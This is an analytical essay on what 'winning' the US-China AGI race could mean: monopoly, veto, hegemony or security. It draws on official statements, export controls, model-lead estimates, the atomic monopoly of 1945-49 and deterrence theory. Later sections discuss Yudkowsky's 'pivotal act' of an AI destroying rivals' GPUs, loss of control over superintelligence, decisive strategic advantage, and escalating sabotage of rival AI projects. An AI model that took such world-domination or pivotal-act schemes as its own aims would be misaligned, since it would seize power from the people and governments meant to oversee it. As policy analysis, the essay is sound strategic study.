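# What "winning" the AGI race means: monopoly, veto, hegemony or security

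## Four things "winning" can mean

The AGI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China and among their companies, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Race advocates are the officials, companies and writers who argue that a given country or alliance must get there first, or stay ahead. They usually say much more about why losing would be terrible than about what the winner would have. Winning could mean any of four things. A country might be the only one with AGI. It might be able to stop other countries from building it. It might be able to dictate terms to them on matters unrelated to AI. Or it might simply be safe from a rival that tries to dictate terms to it. These call for different policies, and a country could have one without the rest.

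### What officials have called the prize

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on his platform Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the same post, which appears in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he claimed that the United States is leading China "and all others" and attacked critics of AI and data centers, but he did not say what the winner wins. In another post that day, which appears in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or gold. This suggests that the prize is economic, but two rivals can both make large economic gains from AI.

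Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the stakes higher six days earlier, at an event held by the news site Breitbart. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports him as saying that neither Israel's Iron Dome missile defense nor America's own defenses would matter. The Straits Times interpreted the remark as aimed at Americans who object to large data centers in their neighborhoods, so it is probably better evidence of how the administration promotes AI at home than of any settled strategy.

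The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), issued in July under the heading "Winning the Race", is more considered. In its introduction, three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, write that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare this with the space race. The comparison is odd if taken seriously, because after American astronauts reached the moon first, in 1969, the Soviet Union went on launching rockets, building space stations and pointing missiles at the United States. A country that won AI in that way would gain prestige, know-how and some industries, but its rival would still be a superpower.

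The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit call for AGI itself. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, all twelve commissioners backed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, with Congress funding the work of "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which means those orders are filled first. The commissioners described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership".

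Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, and that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He did not say what the first mover would do with its head start. The Commission's top ten recommendations a year later, as listed in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, include a national goal for quantum computing but no public AGI program. One item, on the race in advanced technologies including AI, is in a classified annex, so the commissioners may have been more specific in private.

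### Leadership, the weaker usage

In the Action Plan, the White House mostly seeks leadership, meaning the best models and the most computing power, users and influence over technical standards. The plan's recommendations range from environmental permits for data centers to chatbots for federal employees. The White House also wants to export the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. In *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called winning non-negotiable and described it as a world that "continues to run on American technology". A later White House page, *Lead the World in SI*, has the same aim of keeping technological leadership in American hands.

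A country can have all of this while its rival also has AGI, keeps developing it, ignores the leader's demands and uses it to threaten the leader. Leadership is therefore none of the four victories, though it may well help a country toward one of them. For example, a country can cut off chips to a rival that depends on them, and some of the Action Plan is about doing this. The White House describes denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security, and wants new export controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines.

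That is the part of the plan closest to holding a rival back, and the administration has not pursued it very consistently. When Bessent was asked in May about reports that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several large Chinese firms, he said there had been "a lot of back and forth" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In the Action Plan's passage on testing models for security risks, the White House treats the dangers of American systems as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. The passage is about the models of the time, not AGI, but the White House would probably not have written it if it had expected the United States to keep the technology to itself.

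China's published aims also differ greatly from the four victories. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, and the plan's main targets are for how widely AI is used. AI agents, smart devices and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, with an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" to follow by 2035. China could meet all these targets even if the United States had better models. An older State Council plan, from 2017, does seek a lead over other countries, since it aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but leadership is not one of the four victories.

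Published targets do not prove what a government wants. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes a much larger goal to Beijing, displacing the United States as the leading global power, and sees AI as one of the sectors in which China seeks dominance. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank and not an official, described China's aim as prevention, telling a conference in Malaysia that it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", in remarks NDTV Profit reported alongside Bessent's. He also said that China's control of rare earths, which the electronics industry needs, would deny the United States AI for evil purposes. If anyone in the Chinese government shares Gao's view, the United States and China are each racing partly to prevent a victory that the other has not clearly said it wants.

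### Terms from AI and from nuclear strategy

People use "AGI" loosely, and so does the Commission. It defines AGI as systems as good as humans or better across all cognitive domains, which is roughly the ordinary meaning, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain that matters strategically. A country with AGI would have something like an enormous supply of capable staff, while superintelligence might give it plans and weapons that no human staff could devise. Many race advocates expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence because AGI systems could do AI research themselves. If they are right, it hardly matters which of the two a politician names, but it matters a great deal if the step turns out to be slow or hard.

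American officials have recently made the vocabulary more confusing. On 8 October 2026, Trump declared that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be the enemy (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*). When the White House writes about leading the world in "SI", it means AI in general, including today's products. From here on, "superintelligence" always has its technical sense.

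A lead is the time that a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated Trump's claim from that January half true. Industry leaders and experts put Chinese models a few months behind American ones, although the United States had a commanding advantage in the number and quality of chips. The size of the gap in ability depends on how fast ability is growing as well as on the lead in months. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead then scores 2^(L/d) times as high as the follower. If ability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If progress speeds up until ability doubles every two months, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable.

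This is one reason race advocates think even a short lead could become decisive. But followers can copy, and they may need less time than the leader took if they can learn from its finished product. On the day of Bessent's remark, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of data a language model processes) from American systems.

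The United States, Russia and China also have nuclear weapons, which limit what any of them can do to the others. A state has a secure deterrent, or second-strike capability, when enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. If an attacker could destroy 95 percent of a state's 400 warheads, 20 would remain, and the attacker would have to decide whether it could bear 20 nuclear explosions on its cities, or fewer if its missile defenses stopped some. States try to keep more of their weapons safe from attack by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers around on land. A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a state's nuclear forces before it can use them. An attacker could try to disable them by cutting the links between a government and its launch crews, which would leave the missiles intact but unusable.

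Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, drew the remaining distinction, between deterrence and compellence, in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from acting, such as "Do not invade, or we will retaliate." Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act, or stop something already under way, such as "Shut down that data center by Friday." Schelling considered deterrence usually easier. The deterring side makes its threat and waits, for years if necessary, and the other side can comply by doing nothing, with little loss of pride. Compellence needs a deadline, because a demand without one is easy to put off. The side that gives in does so visibly and has to trust that another demand will not follow.

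Schelling also distinguished both kinds of threat from brute force, in which one side takes or destroys what it wants without needing its victim's cooperation. A government that wrecks a rival's data center with a cyberattack has used brute force. If it then demands that the rival close its other data centers, it is using compellence.

### The four meanings

These terms allow fairly exact definitions of the four kinds of victory. For each kind, it helps to ask who holds power over whom, about what, for how long, and how many states could achieve it at once.

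Monopoly means that one state or alliance has AGI and no rival does. A monopoly does not by itself force other states to obey its holder. The Soviet Union, for example, did not obey the United States in the years when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. A monopoly ends when a rival builds, buys or steals AGI.

Veto means the power to stop or hold back a rival's AGI program against its will, by force, by threats or by withholding something the program needs. This power covers only the program, so a state could hold a veto over China's AI program and have no say over Taiwan, trade or China's constitution. It has to last as long as the rival keeps trying, so a single successful act of sabotage would count only as a delay. Two states can also hold vetoes over each other's programs, which some strategists call mutual sabotage.

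Hegemony is the power to dictate terms to rivals on matters they regard as vital beyond AI itself, such as territory, alliances, armed forces and perhaps the form of government. Two rivals cannot have it over each other. The cases made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by the AI company Anthropic bear most directly on this meaning. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. But a state that could make China withdraw a territorial claim would have hegemony even if it could not run China.

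Security is freedom from being coerced or conquered by a rival that has AGI. A state can be secure without being able to compel others, or even having AGI of its own, as long as it can refuse a rival's demands. Several states can be secure at once, and in principle all of them can. Security has to last as long as any rival has AGI, which may be a very long time.

| Meaning | Power over whom | About what | For how long | How many states at once |
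|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Nobody, by itself | Possession of AGI | Until a rival gets AGI | One state or alliance |
| Veto | A rival's AGI program | AI only | While the holder can keep stopping the program | More than one, if each can stop the other |
| Hegemony | Rival governments | Matters they regard as vital, beyond AI | While rivals cannot refuse | One over any given rival |
| Security | Nobody | The holder's own vital interests | While any rival has AGI | Any number |
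| Leadership (weaker usage) | Nobody, though customers may come to depend on the leader | Quality, market share, standards | Until someone overtakes the leader | Usually one in each field |

### One sentence, four readings

Trump's slogan uses the verb "win" twice and gives only the first one an object. A reader who thinks of monopoly will take it to mean that whoever gets AGI first will be the only one to have it. Someone worried about Chinese laboratories may take it to mean that the first to get there can shut the others down. The second "wins", with no object, most naturally suggests winning everything, which is hegemony. But the slogan is also true on a modest reading, where no other country can coerce the one that stays ahead in AI. Trump's other post that day, about economic development, supports none of these readings and fits leadership instead.

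The Action Plan opens with a quotation from Trump in which he calls it a national security imperative to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance could be "unchallenged" because no other state has comparable technology, because any state that tries to build it fails, because states that have it don't dare to cross the United States, or because those that do dare can't harm the country. The word "technological" suggests leadership, and researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, kept it when they summarized the administration's goal in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan's introduction also mentions "economic and military benefits", but the same sentence on the government's website, under *AI Action Plan*, has "economic and security benefits". Military benefits could be used to attack, compel or defend.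 Security benefits sound like defense, although governments have called many things security.

The Commission's phrase about racing to and acquiring AGI is clearer, because one can check whether a country has acquired it. Taken literally, the phrase means that the United States succeeds on the day it has AGI, even if China has it a week later. Kuiken's "first mover" also implies that there is a second. Yet he says he would rather have the American government hold the capability than the Chinese government, as if only one of them could have it. That would be a monopoly, and acquiring AGI does not create one unless something also stops the other country from acquiring it.

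Bessent's remark is the hardest to interpret because it is about losing. If China pulls away, it might have AGI alone for some years, or be able to disable American laboratories or dictate terms to Washington. The talk of defense budgets and Iron Dome suggests the last of these, in which the United States loses its security because China has gained hegemony. If Bessent meant this and is right, the United States needs to prevent Chinese hegemony. That doesn't mean it needs hegemony of its own, since security would be enough to avoid the outcome he fears. Race advocates often argue directly from the horror of losing to the necessity of winning, and they tend to define winning as more than what is needed to avoid the loss.

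His other statements suggest that he can accept a China that has advanced AI. In May 2026 he told CNBC that talks with Beijing were possible "because we are in the lead", and that their purpose included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which he described a dialogue where the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. Such an arrangement makes sense if both states expect to keep building these systems, so it is consistent with winning as leadership or security. It would be strange if Washington expected to have AGI alone, though a government might also talk to a rival while hoping to stop it later.

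A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings differ. An American company builds AGI in January, and a Chinese company builds it in June of the same year. The United States had a monopoly for five months, and it has leadership for as long as its systems stay better. Either it had no effective veto or it chose not to use one. It has hegemony only if it can now make Beijing give way on something vital, and we can't infer that from who built AGI first. Its security depends on what China can do to it with AGI, which could be the same if the Chinese company had finished first.

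## Monopoly: being the only one with AGI

The American company in that example had AGI to itself for five months. Race advocates who want a monopoly think such a period would be extremely valuable, because one side alone could use AGI for science, defense and AI safety research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He was certain that American companies would have them. If China got millions of chips too, the world would be bipolar, and both countries would have what he calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". If it didn't, the world would be unipolar, at least temporarily, and only the United States and its allies would have these systems.

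Amodei doubts that two countries with equally good AI would balance each other. He thinks China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI, and it already has a large industrial base, so parity in AI could leave China ahead in everything else. This gives even someone who would settle for a tie a reason to want sole possession. But the argument rests on a guess about how the two countries would use AGI, which Amodei does little to support. His stated aim is also narrower than monopoly and closer to security. He wants monopoly as a means of keeping China from military dominance, and he says that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

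A monopoly has already been used for defense on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The side that has the model first can repair its software before the other side can attack with the same ability.

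A monopolist could also take the time to be careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies will skip prudent testing and governments will be reluctant to regulate. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. This seems to me the weak point in the safety argument for monopoly, because a lead improves safety only if its holder is willing to use it to slow down, and a government that always wants a larger lead will never do so. Slowing down may shrink the lead less than expected, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese laboratories learn from American releases, so if American companies held each model back for six months of tests,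 Chinese laboratories would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

### What a monopolist has to get right

A monopoly on AGI requires all of the following:

1. The country or alliance builds AGI before anyone else.
2. Nobody steals the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.
3. Rivals can't get enough chips to build AGI themselves.
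4. Rivals can't copy the model through its outputs. In distillation, a laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers.
5. Nobody else works out the method independently, and nobody who has AGI releases the weights for all to download.

The United States is well placed to reach AGI first. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Theft is harder to judge because a competent thief would keep it secret.

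Washington has put most of its effort into chips. Its export controls date from 2022, and it has tightened them several times, for example by banning Nvidia's H800 in October 2023 after Chinese companies had bought it legally. Amodei argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but could hardly hide ten billion, so China might get tens of thousands of banned chips but not millions. Prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The larger gap in the controls is legal remote access. As Anthropic explains, American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

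The controls do hurt China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's total AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Yet it puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, a small lead for America given its advantage in computing power.

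On present evidence, this condition fails first, partly because rivals can copy a model through its outputs. They can start the day a company puts the model on sale, and American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of such copying in September. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. A company could prevent this copying by keeping AGI in-house, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next chips.

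It isn't clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Interconnects, an AI newsletter, called it the strongest open model ever and argued that distillation explains at most a small part of it. If so, the would-be monopolist is in a worse position, because cutting off access to its model wouldn't stop engineers in Beijing from building strong models themselves. Once people know that something is possible, they often repeat it quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

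China is now six or seven months behind the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not draw on American work at all, whether through distillation, theft or published research. By that estimate, perfect secrecy would roughly double the lead, and an AGI monopoly would still end in little more than a year.

The monopoly could end sooner if the company with AGI released the model's weights even once. 80,000 Hours notes that most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, although Anthropic thinks they are moving away from this. American companies might do it too, even after deciding against it. Mark Zuckerberg defended open models in 2024, after which Meta backed away from them and then planned to "eventually" release open versions of its next models.

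### How long the lead is now

Recent estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to eight months. They come from Epoch AI, Anthropic, CAISI (the American government's center for testing AI models), AISI (its British counterpart) and Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones.

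| Source | Comparison | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Index combining many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | Same index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two with questions kept private | About 8 months |
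| AISI | Open and closed models, July 2026 | Hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | Chinese and American models, March 2026 | Votes by people comparing two answers | "Effectively closed" |
| Anthropic | Chinese and American models, May 2026 | Refers to estimates, gives no method | "At least several months" |

Stanford's is the outlier. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's best model, a difference of 39 points or 2.7 percent. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink it to 1.6 percent without changing how the models compare. The difference in points is what matters. On a standard chess-style scale, a model that is *D* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which for 39 points is about 56 percent.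 Epoch AI reports that voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about 56 percent of the time, so the gap that has "effectively closed" is about as wide as the one between a flagship model and its budget version.

Voters probably can't see much of the extra ability when they ask ordinary questions. The same caution applies to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, which put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. It also applies to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), which cited a test of front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see, as evidence that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

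Epoch AI's estimate of four months is low for a different reason: its test for catching up is lenient. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of their resampled scores. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in scores also implies a longer lag. It was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the gap is nearly seven months of progress.

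Some of the remaining differences come from what the tests leave out. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their makers tune them to the public ones, and CAISI's use of private questions may help explain its longer estimate. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so comparisons of public models can understate the American lead. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that release dates add noise, because models appear every few weeks or months and rarely have equal scores. The estimated gap therefore depends on whether one compares the follower's model with the leading model that scores just above it or the one just below. The gap between open and closed models also differs somewhat from the gap between Chinese and American ones, since Alibaba sells some closed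 models and Google gives away some open ones.

Anthropic would gain from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but its estimate of "at least several months" is consistent with most of the others. A gap of 6 to 8 months seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking from an earlier 6 to 10 months, whereas Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still lists 6 to 7 months in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the overall gap to 9 months.

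Each measured gap is the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A monopoly depends on how long China will need to match today's American models. That could take longer than the measured gaps if chips become scarcer, or less time if AI progress speeds up everywhere.

### Temporary and permanent monopoly

A lead of six to eight months gives a monopoly of about the same length. If Anthropic got the 12-to-24-month lead it wants, the monopoly might last a year or two. More chips can lengthen the monopoly, but only slowly.

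No finite advantage in chips gives a permanent monopoly, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Amodei guessed that it falls about fourfold each year. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower and has just enough to train AGI. The follower can train AGI once the cost has fallen by a factor of *R*, which takes log *R* / log 4 years. With 16 times the computing power, the leader would have AGI alone for two years, and with 256 times, for four. The leader could gain time by keeping its efficiency tricks secret. If the follower's costs fell only twofold a year, a sixteenfold advantage would last four years. But the follower will also be buying or making chips, which shortens the wait, and China's actual lag is far below two years.

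Amodei hopes that AI will help build smarter AI, turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Epoch AI thinks the gains from this are perhaps noticeable today but not "game-changing", and expects that to change in the next few years. If it does, and the leader has superintelligence by the time the follower has AGI, the leader will have a monopoly on superintelligence but no longer on AGI, because speeding up its own progress doesn't slow the follower's.

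To make a monopoly permanent, the leader needs a veto, meaning the power to stop everyone else from ever building AGI. (Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors use "strategic monopoly" for this kind of power rather than for possession of AGI.) Chip controls are already a mild form of veto. Amodei promised only a *chance* of a lasting advantage, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the competition has no finish line.

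### The atomic monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That is at least six times as long as the monopoly on AGI that America's present lead in AI would give it.

The Americans tried to meet similar conditions. They guarded the designs and, together with Britain, tried to corner the world's known uranium, much as governments now try to control chips. But the Soviet Union mined uranium in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy. The US government itself published a general account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, within days of Hiroshima. Soviet physicists would very probably have built a bomb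 without any of this help, but later. In the summer of 1949, shortly before the American monopoly ended, the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient either. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. When he met the other foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet minister, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement.

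The Baruch Plan was the main attempt to turn the American atomic monopoly into a lasting settlement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, starting with the mines. The authority would have inspectors, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. In its view, the plan meant opening its territory to inspectors and ending its own program while the Americans stayed armed for an unspecified period. A UN commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted, and the Soviet program continued.

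In June 1948 Stalin cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade almost eleven months after it began, when American and British transport planes had kept the city supplied through the winter. The bomb may have deterred him from shooting the planes down, but it didn't deter him from starting the blockade, and there is little sign that it compelled him to end it.

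The United States could have kept its atomic monopoly longer only by using force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In practice this would have meant attacking the Soviet Union, which Truman did not do.

Race advocates can fairly object that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It could not be sure that 50 would defeat a country that had just lost more than 20 million people and kept fighting. The owner of AGI, by contrast, could run as many copies as its chips allowed from the first day. That difference is real, but even a million copies of an excellent engineer would still have to turn their skill into weapons. Some of what they might do, such as breaking into computers,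 requires little beyond the copies themselves. New missiles or submarines require factories, testing and time, and the present lead would give the owner only months.

A better objection is that AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help design its successor. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead. If AGI packed ten years of research into six months, a six-month lead could matter more than the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Nobody knows whether AGI would speed up research that much. Physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and the follower would get the same acceleration once it had AGI too.

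But the comparison also overstates the monopolist's leverage in one way. Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to answer an American threat, yet it refused to give way on Berlin or the bomb. Russia and China would already have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons when an American AGI monopoly began.

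## Veto: the power to stop rivals' programs

A monopoly on AGI ends when a rival builds its own, which at present would probably take less than a year. A lead of a week would be enough for a country that could stop its rivals' programs before they finished, and in principle such a country would need no lead at all.

For people whose main worry is the safety of AI, a veto may be the only kind of winning worth having. A country that merely leads can be careful only while its lead lasts, but one with a veto could spend ten years on testing. That extra time is the only way a veto makes the holder's own program safer. A veto could also keep dangerous systems from spreading to more developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each AGI program has a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent, with five programs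 and about 40 percent with ten. Real programs would share many of their mistakes, so the total would probably grow more slowly. Still, a veto lets a country limit the number of programs, which a lead alone does not.

### Pivotal acts

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extreme version of this idea well before most governments took an interest in AGI. He calls it a "pivotal act", a very large action that the first group with powerful AI takes to prevent everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he gave the example of burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said he wouldn't recommend this particular act, and used it to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

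A pivotal act is attractive because the builders need to make their AI safe for only one task and can leave everything else until nobody is racing them. But an AI capable of destroying chips all over the world, including those of nuclear powers, could also do many other things, and Yudkowsky himself thinks no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same year that a laboratory with such a plan gives everyone else good reason to fear it, which makes cooperation harder. If the Chinese government learned of an American plan to burn its chips, it would correctly regard the plan as preparation for an attack.

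In 2023 Yudkowsky called for governments to enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI. Its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," in words that appear in *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. This requires no AGI, only weapons that governments already have and the will to use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner also wants the winner to enforce safety norms on other countries, but as one part of a much wider power over them.

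### Delaying, capping and ending a program

Stopping a rival's program can mean delaying it, capping it or ending it for good. A state delays a program by doing damage that the rival can repair in months or years. It caps a program when the rival keeps working but stays below a limit, and inspectors can check that it does. It ends a program for good when the rival gives up or can never try again.

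Delaying a rival's program is easiest because the rival doesn't have to cooperate. Capping it requires the rival to keep admitting inspectors. Ending it is hardest because its engineers keep their knowledge, so either their government has to change its mind or someone has to keep them from chips and laboratories indefinitely.

A delay also helps a follower more than a leader. If China is seven months behind, setting the American program back by seven months erases the American lead, whereas setting China back by the same amount gives the United States a fourteen-month lead and will soon have to be repeated. Anyone who wants a veto so that they can spend years on safety needs at least a cap.

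### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would begin stopping each other's programs before anyone had superintelligence, and that laggards could do it as well as leaders. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff between two superpowers with secure deterrents. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

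Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, China faces a rival with vastly more powerful AI. Either prospect gives China reason to disable the project before it is finished, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should try to get far ahead.

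In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt extend the argument to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first but could still threaten sabotage. This departs sharply from the usual picture of the race, because a country needs enough spies, hackers or missiles to hold such a veto, but it doesn't need better AI than its victim.

The argument depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that wanted to interfere could escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks and finally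 wider hostilities. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss these steps in advance, and to move toward inspections and joint off-switches.

In Schelling's terms, sabotage is brute force, while the threat of sabotage is deterrence if the rival hasn't yet started the forbidden activity. Hendrycks's main candidate for that activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research entirely on their own. If a government demanded an end to the training of large models in general, that would be compellence, because companies in both countries are already training them.

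### Delaney's three premises

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument so that one can put numbers on it. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and for simplicity he takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. His premises, with the probability he gives each, are:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China is no longer a great power.
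2. If so, China will attack American AI development and set it back by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent).

Each premise could fail in several ways. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing may not see the danger in time. Or it may see the danger but expect its nuclear weapons to protect it, since disabling all of them would be very hard even for an early superintelligence. China might also prefer to steal the American model, or to follow closely behind, rather than attack. On the other side, Washington could hardly reassure China with promises, because nobody could enforce them once the United States had superintelligence. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating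 China, but notes that hawks may prevail in Washington, or that the government may think Beijing is bluffing.

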